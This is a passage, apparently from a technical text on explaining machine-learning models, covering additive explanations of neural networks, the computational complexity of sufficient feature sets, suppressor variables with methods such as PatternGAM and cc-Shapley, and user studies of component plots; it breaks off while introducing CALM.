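When a model is not additive, no set of single-feature curves can describe it completely, but some sets describe it better than others. In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) obtained such curves by distillation, which trains a simple "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a complicated "teacher". Their teachers were neural networks, and the students were additive models made of splines or boosted trees.

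They first checked that the curves described the teacher and not just the data. Using a known additive function of eight features, they trained two networks as teachers, a large one with a typical error of 0.14 and a small one with an error of 0.48. The large network's student learned nearly the true curves, while the small network's student learned cruder ones. They then used the curves to predict where each network would go wrong. The large network's error rose from 0.14 to 0.17 at points where its curves differed from the truth, and the small network's error fell from 0.48 to 0.42 at points where its curves were right.

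Adding interactions to the function changed the curves predictably. The term x₁x₂ did not change the curve for x₂, because x₁ averages zero. The term |x₃| raised to the power 2|x₄| added a peak of shape 1/(2|x₄| + 1) to the curve for x₄, which is the term's average over x₃. A student's curve for a feature thus includes the part of the interactions that a sum of single-feature curves can represent.

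On real data, Tan and colleagues compared the students' curves with three other sets: partial dependence, SHAP values averaged at each feature value, and gradients multiplied by feature values and averaged the same way. The table shows the typical error in reproducing the large network's output.

| Dataset | Spline student | Partial dependence | Averaged SHAP | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.20 |
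| Loan scores | 1.71 | 3.85 | 4.83 | 5.93 |
| Telescope events | 1.75 | 3.17 | 2.15 | 2.93 |
| Pneumonia deaths | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Home-equity credit | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The students had an advantage because they were trained to minimise this error. If the features were independent, partial dependence would give the closest additive approximation, so a student could not improve on it. The large gap for loan scores therefore probably comes from dependence between the features.

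A student can have lower error and still have curves that are less faithful in some respects. If the teacher computes x₁x₂ and an unused third feature equals that product in the data, as in an earlier example, a student can attribute the entire output to the third feature. The teacher's partial dependence curve for that feature would be flat, correctly showing that the teacher does not use it, though the curves for x₁ and x₂ might be flat as well.

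The students predicted the actual outcomes about as accurately as the network did for pneumonia (AUROC of 82.1 versus the network's 82.2) and credit (79.5 versus 79.4). For bicycle rentals, the student's typical error was 0.98 and the network's was 0.38, so the curves left out much of what made the network accurate.

Besides computing these scores, Tan and colleagues ran experiments in which they knew what should change. They added 1 to the bicycle-rental outcome wherever humidity was between 55 and 65 and retrained the network, and the student's humidity curve rose by about 1 in that range. In the credit data, the student's curves went in the expected direction for all 16 features except the number of months since the most recent account was opened. When they varied this feature directly in the network, the output rose for 70% of applicants, although it was expected to fall. This confirmed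 that the student's curve was right on average, but one curve cannot describe the effect on every applicant, since the output did not rise for the other 30%.

### Measuring how additive a network is

Before trusting such curves, one would like to know how large the model's interactions are. *The Quadrilateral Loss* measures them with four evaluations of the model. Take two cases, x and y, and exchange their values of feature i to get x′ and y′. Then compute

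Qᵢ = F(x) − F(x′) − F(y′) + F(y)

In an additive model, every component appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so Qᵢ is zero. For F = x₁x₂, Qᵢ is (x₁ − y₁)(x₂ − y₂). If the features can take all combinations of their values, F is additive exactly when Qᵢ is zero for every feature and every pair of cases. The measure also works for piecewise linear networks, where the usual test for interactions, a mixed second derivative, is zero almost everywhere even if the interactions are strong.

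Averaging Qᵢ over the second case, y, gives the sum of all interaction terms containing feature i in Bordt and von Luxburg's interventional decomposition. So if Qᵢ is always zero, the SHAP values are the model's centred components.

One can also add λ times the average of Qᵢ² to the training loss, where λ is a constant, to make a network more additive. On Californian house prices, λ = 0.1 reduced this average by 91%, from 0.855 to 0.073, while the mean squared prediction error rose only from 0.370 to 0.378. Because the average is of squared values, the typical size of Qᵢ fell by less, about 71%. The largest λ removed nearly all the interactions but raised the error to 0.470. On a small wine-quality dataset, a moderate penalty improved accuracy in all ten training runs.

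With the other features held at their averages, the plotted effects of median income and house age hardly changed as the penalty weight λ increased. The curves for latitude and longitude kept changing shape until λ was about 10, because in the unpenalised network they depended on the values at which the other features were held. However, the penalised network is a new model, so its curves do not explain the original one. Even when the average interaction is small, interactions can be large in rare cases.

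### Networks built by hand

More recent tests extend the approach to other kinds of model. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs datasets with models of known structure and calculates the true contributions relative to a baseline input. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses synthetic data with linear effects, nonlinear effects or interactions, and one can derive the contributions for each case. Its proposed explainer assigned the least importance to irrelevant features in every setting. As with the *EXACT* images, a trained classifier may not have learned the intended rule.

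Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, avoid that problem by setting the weights of 14 graph neural networks by hand instead of training them. Each network detects one chemical pattern in a molecule, and the networks made no errors on millions of real molecules. The correct explanation highlights the atoms in the pattern, and an explainer passes a network's test if it ranks those atoms above all the others in every molecule that contains the pattern.

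Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a straight path from a baseline to the input, did best. But its results depended heavily on the last step of the network, which combines the evidence from all the atoms. The method passed for 11 of the 14 patterns when that step used products but for only one when it took a maximum, although both versions of each network gave the same classifications. Two explainers designed for graph networks, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, mostly did no better than chance.

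Matuszek and colleagues also built a network that detects its pattern reliably but for which Integrated Gradients spreads importance across the whole molecule. A chemist who saw that explanation might conclude that the network had learned a spurious shortcut, when the error was in the explanation. Matuszek and colleagues do not claim that such failures are common in trained networks. The test checks only which atoms the explainer ranks highest, not how much importance it assigns to each. In a network that responds only when the whole pattern is present, the atoms have no separate contributions to recover.

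## Complexity proofs: how hard it is to compute a guaranteed explanation

The sufficiency score described earlier tests only one set of replacement values, so some researchers look for a guarantee that covers every value. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if holding those features at their current values keeps the prediction the same, whatever values the other features take. The full set of features is always sufficient, so the aim is to find a small sufficient set.

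### A classifier worked by hand

Suppose a lender approves an applicant when

score = 0.2 + f₁(missed payments) + f₂(income) + f₃(debt)

is at least zero. The table shows the three components for one applicant.

| Feature | Value for this applicant | Lowest value | Highest value | Largest possible fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.6 | −2.2 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Income | 1.4 | −0.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
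| Debt | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The score is 3.0, so the lender approves. If some features can vary, the worst possible score is 3.0 minus the sum of the largest possible drops in their components, because each component can reach its lowest value regardless of the others. The worst score is −2.6 if all the features can vary, −1.0 if only income is fixed, and −1.4 if only debt is fixed. Fixing only missed payments gives a worst score of 0.2, so this feature alone guarantees approval and is the smallest sufficient set.

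With more features, one can sort them by largest possible fall and hold them in that order, largest first, until the falls of the rest add up to no more than the score. This always finds a smallest set, because holding the features with the largest falls leaves the least room for the others to lower the score. The order can differ from that of the contributions. Missed payments contributes the least to this applicant's score but could lower it the most.

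Income and debt together are also sufficient, since the worst score is again 0.2, but neither is sufficient alone. Such a set is called subset-minimal because no feature can be removed without losing sufficiency, though a different sufficient set may be smaller. A method that removes features one at a time can end with a subset-minimal set and miss a smaller one. If it removes missed payments first, income and debt are still sufficient, but it must then keep both.

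For a rejected applicant, the same method uses each component's highest value. Suppose the three components are −2.2, −0.1 and 0.3, giving a score of −1.8. They can rise by at most 2.8, 1.9 and 0.6, so the smallest set that guarantees rejection is missed payments and income. Another type of explanation is the smallest set of features whose change could reverse the decision. Here a change in either missed payments or income would be enough.

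### Which explanations are easy to compute

The hand calculation needs only the lowest and highest value of each component. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) work out when a computer can find these values quickly, and when it can quickly compute several other kinds of explanation.

Their results use a few standard terms. A problem is solvable in polynomial time if the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. NP contains the problems for which a "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and coNP contains those for which a "no" answer has such a proof. Whether a set is sufficient is typically a coNP question, because a single input that changes the prediction proves that the set is insufficient. #P is the class of counting problems, such as how many inputs a classifier accepts. A problem is hard for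 a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class. NP-hard, coNP-hard and #P-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm unless every problem in NP has one (P = NP), which most researchers doubt.

In the table, "easy" means polynomial time and "hard" means hard for one of these classes.

| Problem | Short list of values per feature, any components | Continuous features, splines | Continuous features, neural networks |
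|---|---|---|---|
| Find a smallest sufficient set | easy | easy | hard |
| Find a smallest set whose change reverses the prediction | easy | easy | hard |
| Decide whether a feature can ever affect the prediction | hard | easy | hard |
| Compute SHAP values, regression | easy | easy | hard |
| Compute SHAP values, classification | hard | hard | hard |

For features that take whole numbers in a very large range, the answers are the same as for continuous features, except that the third problem is hard for splines too.

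If a feature has only a few possible values, a computer can try them all, so the type of component makes no difference. A cubic spline can reach its lowest value only at the end of a piece or where its slope is zero, and those points are easy to solve for. A neural network with one input can have a huge number of bends if it is deep enough, and there is no general shortcut for finding its lowest point.

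The third problem is unusual because it is easier for continuous features. If the other components are splines, their sum takes every value between its minimum and maximum. Unless the classifier always gives the same answer, that sum gets close enough to the threshold that any component that isn't flat can change the decision. When each feature has only a few possible values, the sum can skip over the threshold, so an algorithm has to check whether any combination of values lands close enough to it.

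For SHAP, Bassan and colleagues assume independent features. In regression, SHAP then gives the centred component, as derived earlier, and computing it requires only one average per feature. In classification, they explain the yes-or-no decision after the threshold. The average of that decision is the share of inputs that the classifier accepts, so computing SHAP involves counting accepted inputs. Analysts usually explain the log-odds of an additive classifier instead, which is the same problem as in regression.

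Rounding can also help with the counting. For example, if every component value is a multiple of 0.01, there are few possible totals. A computer can then go through the features one by one, recording what share of inputs reaches each total. This works when each feature has a short list of values. The explanation then describes the rounded model, which may occasionally give a different decision from the original.

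Bassan and colleagues also classify EBMs, like neural networks, as hard for continuous features, which looks like a mistake. By their definition, every tree in a component splits on the same feature. If the trees contain 10,000 thresholds in total, the component is constant between neighbouring thresholds, so a computer can find its lowest value by checking 10,001 points. By their own argument, the smallest sufficient set is then easy to find. In practice, EBMs bin each feature into a short list of values anyway.

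Additive structure greatly reduces the complexity of finding a smallest sufficient set. In an ordinary neural network, this problem is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, which covers questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every possible response?" Researchers believe that such problems are harder than NP-complete ones. For a NAM, the problem is in a lower class, and it can be solved in polynomial time if each feature has a short list of possible values. A NAM has no such advantage when the problem is to decide whether a feature can ever affect the prediction.

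### An algorithm for neural additive models

Hardness results concern the worst case, and actual NAMs use small networks. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier, a program that can prove a statement about a network for every input in a region. Each feature may vary within a chosen radius of its current value. For a positive prediction, the algorithm works as follows.

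1. For each component, the verifier computes a range that must contain the lowest output.
2. The algorithm asks the verifier whether the output always stays above the middle of that range. The answer rules out half of it. The algorithm repeats this step for all components in parallel.
3. It stops when the ranges are narrow enough to rank the features by their largest possible fall. It usually doesn't need the exact values.
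4. It then finds how many features from the top of the ranking it has to hold, again by halving. Each check is one query about the whole model, so 23 features take about five queries.

Earlier methods remove features one at a time, making a query about the whole model for each, and guarantee only a subset-minimal result. The table compares average set sizes and running times on 50 cases per dataset, excluding trivial cases such as those that need every feature.

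| Dataset | New algorithm | Removal in fixed order | Removal ordered by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 30 features | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| Loan repayment, 20 features | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| Home-equity credit, 23 features | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

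The new algorithm found the smallest sets on average, but it was the slowest method on the home-equity credit data. On the breast cancer data, the older methods took longer on average than the stated limit of 600 seconds. Many of those runs probably stopped before they finished removing features, which would exaggerate the difference in size. On the loan repayment data, removing features in a good order was enough to get sets of nearly the same size.

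Near-ties between features slow the ranking. In a test with two almost identical networks, the ranking took 8 seconds when their outputs differed by 0.1 and 37 seconds when they differed by one ten-millionth.

Bassan and colleagues also replaced each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took only 5 to 7 seconds, but the verifier confirmed 31% of the resulting sets on loan repayment and 25% on home-equity credit. The researchers attribute the failures to extreme values that the samples missed, but 1,000 points should trace a single curve quite well. The check on the whole model is a more likely cause, because 1,000 samples cover very few combinations of 20 features.

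For networks this small, a verifier may not be necessary. Each component has three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units and takes one input, so its graph has at most 65 × 65 × 33, or about 139,000, straight pieces. A computer could list them all and find the exact minimum. The hardness proof in the same paper relies instead on networks whose depth grows with the size of the problem. Such a network can split one number into its binary digits, so a single feature can encode many yes-or-no choices.

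### What interactions change

In the lender's classifier, the largest falls can be added together because no two components share a feature. With interactions, components can share features, so the income value that is worst for one may be good for another. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that finding a smallest sufficient set for models with interactions is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, even if each component uses at most a fixed number of features. This task is as hard for these models as for ordinary neural networks.

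The proof turns logical rules into models. Each rule holds if at least one of several short conditions is true, as in "A and B, or C and not D". Each condition becomes a component that equals 1 when the condition is true and 0 otherwise, and the constant is −1/2. The score is positive exactly when the rule holds, so finding a smallest sufficient set for the model solves a problem about such rules that is known to be Σ₂ᵖ-hard. The theorem does not specify how many features each component must use for this result to hold, so it doesn't settle the case of two-feature components. Checking whether a given set is sufficient is hard with two-feature components, because minimizing a sum of two-feature terms includes well-known NP-hard problems as special cases.

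Refaeli and colleagues offer two ways to avoid this. One is to require a stronger guarantee, which allows a shared feature to take a different value in each component. In their example, three yes-or-no features have the values 1, 0 and 1, and only x₂ can vary.

| | f₁₂ | f₂₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ = 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The total is positive either way, so holding x₁ and x₃ fixed is sufficient. Under the stronger condition, f₁₂ can be evaluated at x₂ = 0 and f₂₃ at x₂ = 1, which gives a total of −4, so the set fails. Any set that passes is sufficient in the ordinary sense, but it may be larger than necessary. The advantage of the stronger condition is that the worst case for the total is again the sum of the worst cases for each component, and a standard optimisation program can find a smallest set that passes.

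The other way is to restrict the model. If the interactions connect features only within small, separate groups, one can treat each group as a single component, and the ordinary guarantee is exact. The work grows exponentially with the size of the largest group, because the algorithm must consider every subset of that group. Groups can also grow quickly, since pair terms for features 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4 put all four features into one group.

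On all nine datasets, the method for separate groups found smaller sets on average than both removal methods. For home-equity credit, its sets contained 21% of the features and took 710 seconds to compute, compared with at least 55% and 2,991 seconds for the removal methods. For Californian house prices, the sets were almost the same size (15.7% against 15.8%), and the new method took five times as long. The models with separate groups were at most 1.1 percentage points less accurate than models with every possible pair term. Refaeli and colleagues tested the stronger guarantee on the models with all pairs, where the sets were smallest on only four of the nine datasets but computation was faster on eight.

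Interactions therefore remove the advantage of additive models in general, but a designer can keep it by limiting which features interact. On bicycle rental data, going from pairwise interactions in groups of up to four features to interactions of up to four features in groups of up to six raised accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0%, but made the search much harder to complete.

### The model, the data and the domain

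A proof of sufficiency establishes a fact about the model, and verifying it doesn't involve observed outcomes. If the heating-bill model that ignores the walls were used to classify bills as high or low, the energy certificate alone would be a sufficient set, even though it has no effect on the actual bill. The NAM for home-equity credit classified only 69% of cases correctly, and its guarantees are as sound for the wrong predictions as for the correct ones.

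The guarantee also holds only on the stated domain. For home-equity credit, Bassan and colleagues found an average set size of 2.8 features at a radius of 0.1, 3.9 at 0.2 and 5.6 at 0.5. So a small set may mean only that the analyst chose a small radius.

Every feature can vary independently within the radius, so the domain can include people who could not exist. Excluding them would not invalidate a sufficient set, but a smaller set might then be sufficient. For the rejected applicant, fixing missed payments alone does not guarantee rejection, only because the income and debt components could add up to 2.0 or more. If no real applicant has an income that high and debt that low, fixing missed payments alone would guarantee rejection. Unrealistic inputs are a bigger problem when asking which changes could reverse a decision, because the only input that reverses it may be one that no applicant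 could have.

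## Suppressor variables: a correct curve that misleads about the data

A reader can draw a false conclusion about the data even from a component that matches the true function and describes the model exactly. This happens with suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome but improve prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

Suppose a beekeeper wants to know how much honey is in each sealed jar. Let y be the weight of the honey and d the weight of the empty jar, which varies from jar to jar and has nothing to do with how much honey goes in. The beekeeper has two numbers, the gross weight x₁ = y + d and the empty weight stamped on the base, x₂ = d. The best prediction of y is

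x₁ − x₂

and it is always exactly right.

This is an additive model with components x₁ and −x₂, apart from centring. The two weights can vary separately, so no other pair of components fits as well, and recovery is perfect. The two lines also add up to the model's output, so they are faithful. Yet the line for x₂ falls as steeply as the line for x₁ rises, even though heavy jars do not contain less honey than light ones.

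The falling line is correct for jars with the same gross weight, because among those a heavier empty jar means less honey. Gross weight is a collider, a variable with two separate causes, and fixing a collider makes its causes depend on each other even if they are otherwise unrelated. The mistake is to read the line as a comparison among all jars.

If y and d each have variance 1, the best straight-line prediction from gross weight alone has a mean squared error of 0.5. Adding the empty weight reduces the error to 0, although the empty weight alone gives an error of 1, no better than guessing the average. Haufe and colleagues describe a medical case in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model subtracts the part of blood pressure that age accounts for, which gives age a component of its own.

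### From brain recordings to explainers

The argument comes from brain imaging, where researchers often read a classifier's weights as a map of the brain activity behind a task. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes one channel that records the signal of interest plus a heartbeat and another that records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so both get weights of the same size. A surgeon who used such weights to locate a brain function could operate in the wrong place.

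Keeping only the largest weights doesn't solve the problem. In another of their examples, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the second is unrelated to it. The best linear combination of the two raises the correlation to 0.92 but gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one.

Haufe and colleagues also simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels, in which a distractor partly overlapped with the signal. The correlation between the weights and the true map of the signal was 0.44 without a penalty and 0.65 or 0.76 with one, depending on the type of penalty. The weights were consistently large in a corner that contained the distractor but no signal, so they would have passed a stability check.

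Their remedy is the activation pattern, which measures how strongly each channel varies with the model's output ŷ:

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ŷ) / Var(ŷ)

The patterns correlated with the true map at 0.96 to 0.99. The covariance between each channel and the class did about as well and requires no classifier.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, a paper from 2021, brought the same signal-and-distractor model to post-hoc explainers. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, then worked out mathematically what many explainers return. In their example, the class is −1 or 1. Feature x₁ is the class plus noise, x₂ is noise alone, and the two noise terms have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. In the best classifier, the weight of x₂ divided by the weight of x₁ is

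−c × s₁/s₂

With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, this is about −1. Adding x₂ raises accuracy from 87% to 97%, so any accurate model has to use it.

Partial dependence, LIME and interventional SHAP all reproduce the slope of x₂, so they attribute part of the prediction to the suppressor. Conditional SHAP does too, although its supporters call it true to the data. If the weights in the honey example are normally distributed, conditional SHAP gives the empty weight a contribution of (y − d)/4, where y and d are measured from their averages.

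Deletion scores also rate suppressors as important. With the numbers above and weights scaled to length 1, removing x₂ from the classifier raises the squared error from 0.23 to 0.48, so an explainer that highlights x₂ looks faithful. Faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg define it, concerns only the model, and this model relies on x₂, so the result is not the flaw in the scores that Wilming and colleagues take it to be. It does mean that a good faithfulness score does not show that a feature is related to the outcome.

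### The association requirement

Wilming and colleagues want an explainer to assign importance to a feature only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. They found several methods that meet this requirement in their example. One plots the model's average output among cases with a given value of x₂. For the honey model this plot is flat, because the average amount of honey is the same at every jar weight. The successful methods all use the correlations in the data, whereas a method that uses only the model cannot distinguish a suppressor from an informative feature.

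In their later call for formal definitions of explanation, Haufe and colleagues argue that people already assume this requirement when they use explanations. Doctors may reject a good model because it highlights something unrelated to the disease. Researchers looking for new risk factors may waste an experiment on a suppressor. In hiring, a weight on sex could mean that the model discriminates, or that it corrects a test score for bias.

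However, the requirement only forbids crediting features that are not associated with the target, so it cannot replace faithfulness. An explainer that gave every feature zero would satisfy it. So would one that credited wall insulation for Model A's predictions, because insulation is associated with the heating bill, even though Model A ignores the walls.

Testing features one at a time can also miss interactions, as the earlier products of centred features did. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, make this objection with the product of two independent coin flips. (They print it with the values 0 and 1, but it works only with −1 and 1.)

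The same difficulty arises in an example from *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025). The features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where s₁, s₂ and d are independent and normal with mean zero, and the class is the sign of s₁s₂. The best classifier takes the sign of

(x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃)

Explainers based on local slopes assign importance to x₃, a suppressor. But x₁ and x₂ are not associated with the class on their own either, so the requirement would exclude all three features of a perfect classifier if it were applied to one feature at a time over the whole population. The paper's method, PatternLocal, works in the neighborhood of each case and assigns x₃ zero importance.

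### PatternGAM

Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, extend activation patterns to additive models. Their method, PatternGAM, replaces each feature in the earlier formula with its component:

aⱼ = Cov(fⱼ(xⱼ), F) / Var(F)

F is again the model's output before the link function, which equals y in the honey example. The component for gross weight is y + d, whose covariance with y is Var(y), so its pattern is 1. The component for empty weight is −d, whose covariance with y is 0, so its pattern is 0.

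The components add up to F apart from a constant, so the patterns add up to 1. Each pattern is a share of the output's variance, though it can be negative or larger than 1.

The formula uses the model's output rather than the real outcome, which is safe only if the model fits well. In least squares without a penalty, the errors are uncorrelated with every component, so the output and the outcome have the same covariance with each component. If a penalty shrinks the honey model to 0.6x₁ − 0.4x₂, its output becomes 0.6y + 0.2d, and the patterns become 1.2 and −0.2. Haufe and colleagues warned about this in the linear case, because noise left in the output also shows up in the pattern.

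PatternGAM then refits each component separately. As Clark and colleagues explain, components can have very different scales, which makes the values of aⱼ hard to interpret. For a yes-or-no outcome, a logistic regression predicts the outcome from one component at a time, and the plotted curve becomes

bⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + cⱼ

where bⱼ and cⱼ are the fitted slope and constant. A suppressor gets a slope of zero, so its curve is flat. This step uses the actual outcome and so avoids the problem with the shrunken model.

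The table compares these measures for the honey model, using ordinary linear regression for the refit.

| Measure | Gross weight | Empty weight |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the component | 1 | −1 |
| Rise in squared error when the component is deleted | 2 | 1 |
| Rise in squared error after retraining without the feature | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |
| Slope of the curve after the refit | 0.5 | 0 |

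PatternGAM can give zero to an informative feature, because its refit can stretch, shrink or flip a curve but can't change its shape. For example, let x₂ be standard normal and x₁ = x₂ + x₂² + e, where e is independent noise, and let the outcome be x₁ − x₂. The outcome then equals x₂² + e, which depends strongly on x₂. But the component for x₂ is a straight line and has no correlation with x₂², so PatternGAM gives it zero.

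Clark and colleagues tested PatternGAM on the XAI-TRIS image-classification problems, whose informative pixels form known shapes. *EXACT*, also by Clark and colleagues, explains that smoothing the background noise in some versions makes pixels outside a shape correlate with pixels inside it, which turns the outside pixels into suppressors. PatternGAM did significantly better than popular explainers and the usual reading of the components. The score measures how far the reported importance would have to move to match the true shape, but does not penalise missed pixels. It therefore rewards a method for not crediting uninformative pixels, which is what PatternGAM was designed to do.

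They also applied PatternGAM to COMPAS and to MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records, to separate features that carry information about the outcome from those that mainly cancel noise. In a model that predicts death from the MIMIC-IV records, Clark and colleagues identify three roles:

- A classical suppressor is uninformative about death, but the model uses it.
- A negative suppressor is somewhat informative, but the model uses it in the opposite direction.
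- An "indirect cause" predicts death on its own, but the model hardly uses it.

The first two labels describe a difference between a component and a one-feature association, which the data can reveal. The evidence isn't enough to justify the third label. The energy certificate also predicts the heating bill on its own and has a flat component in the true model, but it doesn't cause the bill, even indirectly.

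### When the original curve is the one to read

The original component is more useful than the pattern for debugging the honey model. If a worker enters an empty weight that is 20 grams too high, the prediction will be 20 grams too low. The steep line shows this, whereas a pattern of zero might suggest that the entry doesn't need checking. If the supplier starts stamping the wrong weights on the jars, the predictions will be wrong because of a feature that was never associated with the outcome.

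Haufe and colleagues point out that, in an equivalent example, intervening on the suppressor would not change the model's output, and they question what it means for such a model to "use" a feature. In the honey example, the effect of changing the empty weight depends on whether the gross weight changes too. Putting the honey in a heavier jar raises both weights equally, so the prediction stays the same. Changing only the recorded empty weight changes the prediction by the full amount. A component curve describes this second kind of change because it holds the other inputs fixed.

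They recognise that different people need different information. A developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know which features the model uses. A regulator who finds a protected attribute in a hiring model also needs to know why the model uses it, which requires information about the data. The 2013 paper similarly distinguishes a surgeon, who needs to know where a brain signal originates, from a brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient, which only has to decode the signal accurately.

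Neither the component nor the pattern shows how an intervention would change the outcome. Gross weight has a pattern of 1, but attaching a lead weight to the lid would add no honey. Wilming and colleagues show that the smallest change that reverses their classifier's decision usually involves the suppressor too. That change would alter the decision but not the true class.

A controlled experiment can justify some causal conclusions. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) gives separate rules for experiments that examine what follows a stimulus and those that examine what precedes a response. If a researcher assigns stimuli at random, an association between the stimulus and a brain signal is evidence that the stimulus affects the signal. The paper finds that knowing whether a model predicts brain activity from the task or the task from brain activity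 isn't enough to justify a causal conclusion.

### Adding causal context to Shapley values

Martin and Haufe try to keep the information that features provide jointly without crediting suppressors. Their main example is a diabetes test on patients who ate breakfast when they should have been fasting. Blood glucose is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise

where Y is 1 for the 15% of patients with diabetes and 0 for the rest. C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. The log-odds of diabetes given both measurements are then

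0.4G − 0.16C − 43.73

In this additive model, the line for breakfast carbohydrate (C) falls. At a glucose reading of 135, the probability of diabetes is 66% if C is 60 but only 3% if C is 85, because a large breakfast accounts for the high reading. Someone who read the line as an association between carbohydrate and diabetes could wrongly conclude that people who eat large breakfasts are less likely to have diabetes.

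The ordinary Shapley values that Martin and Haufe examine are conditional ones, computed for the outcome instead of the model's output. Causal-context Shapley (cc-Shapley) values replace the change in the expected outcome when feature j joins a set S with this difference:

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

The notation do(S) means setting the features in S from outside, so their usual causes no longer affect them. If someone set a patient's glucose level, it would no longer depend on diabetes or breakfast, so knowing the breakfast would give no information about diabetes, and carbohydrate therefore gets a value of zero. Glucose still gets credit for being more informative when the breakfast is known. Martin and Haufe prove that a feature's cc-Shapley value is always zero if the causal graph implies that the feature is unrelated to the outcome.

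The drawback is that the cc-Shapley values no longer add up to the prediction. For a patient with G = 135 and C = 85, ordinary Shapley values are about 0.05 for glucose and −0.17 for carbohydrate. Added to the average of 0.15, they give the correct probability of 0.03. The cc-Shapley values are 0.05 and 0, which would give 0.20, so they can't explain why this patient's estimated risk is so low.

A second synthetic example used glucose, average blood sugar and body-mass index as features. Ordinary Shapley values made a high body-mass index look protective, although it raised the risk in the simulated process. The cc-Shapley values had the expected direction, and for this feature they were identical to the results of a one-feature analysis. Martin and Haufe also predicted the level of one protein from seven others in real data. For two of these proteins, ordinary values often disagreed with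 the one-feature associations, and cc-Shapley values were closer to those associations. This pattern is consistent with colliders causing the disagreement, but a real interaction can also make one-feature and joint results differ.

The method requires a causal graph, which data alone usually cannot determine, and it assumes that the features and the outcome have no unmeasured common causes. It also requires fitting two models for each pairing of a feature with a set of other features, so the exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows.

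A cc-Shapley value is computed by intervening on the other features but only observing the one under study, so even with the right graph it does not measure the effect of changing that feature. This is why glucose gets credit for predicting diabetes without causing it. An earlier method, do-Shapley, also intervenes on the feature under study. Martin and Haufe note that it gives no credit to any feature when the outcome causes the features, as in the breakfast example.

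## Studies of people reading component plots

People can draw the wrong conclusion from a component plot even when it describes the model exactly and matches the true function. In the honey example, the falling line for the empty jar does both, yet a reader could conclude from it that heavy jars contain less honey.

Experiments with readers measure whether people can predict what a model will do, whether they notice its flaws, and how much they trust it. Success on one measure does not guarantee success on the others. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier experiment in which people found it easier to simulate a model with few features but were no more willing to follow its predictions. Showing them too much of the model's workings could also lead them to follow it when it was wrong.

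### Predicting what the model will do

In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2023) distilled a neural network that predicts bicycle rentals into additive curves, decision trees, if-then rules and a linear equation. They tested these explanations on 50 people, either PhD students in technical subjects or graduates who had taken a machine-learning course. Each participant saw one explanation and answered the same six questions. The paper's percentages are consistent with groups of 12 for the five-feature explanations and 7 for the two-feature ones.

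| Task | Curves, 5 features | Tree, 5 features | Curves, 2 features | Tree, 2 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked the top two features correctly | 75% | 58% | 100% | 86% |
| Ranked all five features correctly | 45% | 0% | – | – |
| Described the morning and afternoon peaks | 75% | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Calculated the effect of a temperature change | 33% | 25% | 14% | 100% |
| Found an error in the data | 33% | 8% | – | – |
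| Average time (minutes) | 11.7 | 17.5 | 7.2 | 6.2 |

The curves were clearly better for showing a pattern. Nine of the 12 people with five curves described the two daily peaks, and nobody with a tree did. But only one of the seven people with two curves could calculate how the prediction changes when the temperature rises from 15 to 20 at 11 o'clock, while all seven with the small tree could. An additive model should make this easy, because the hour doesn't matter and the reader only has to subtract one height on the temperature curve from another. The tree was presumably easier to use because it shows predictions as numbers, while people reading a curve have to estimate heights from an axis.

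The study counted an answer as correct if it matched the explanation, even though the explanation was much less accurate than the network. The five curves had a typical error of 1.07, almost three times the network's. All six people who saw the linear equation described rentals as rising with the hour. They had read the equation correctly, but the equation didn't show the peaks in rentals.

### CALM: several curves for one feature

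A single curve can't show an interaction. A model with pair terms can, but its reader has to combine a feature's curve with a heatmap (a coloured grid of values) for every feature it interacts with. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes a conditionally additive local model (CALM), which keeps one plot per feature but can draw several curves in it:

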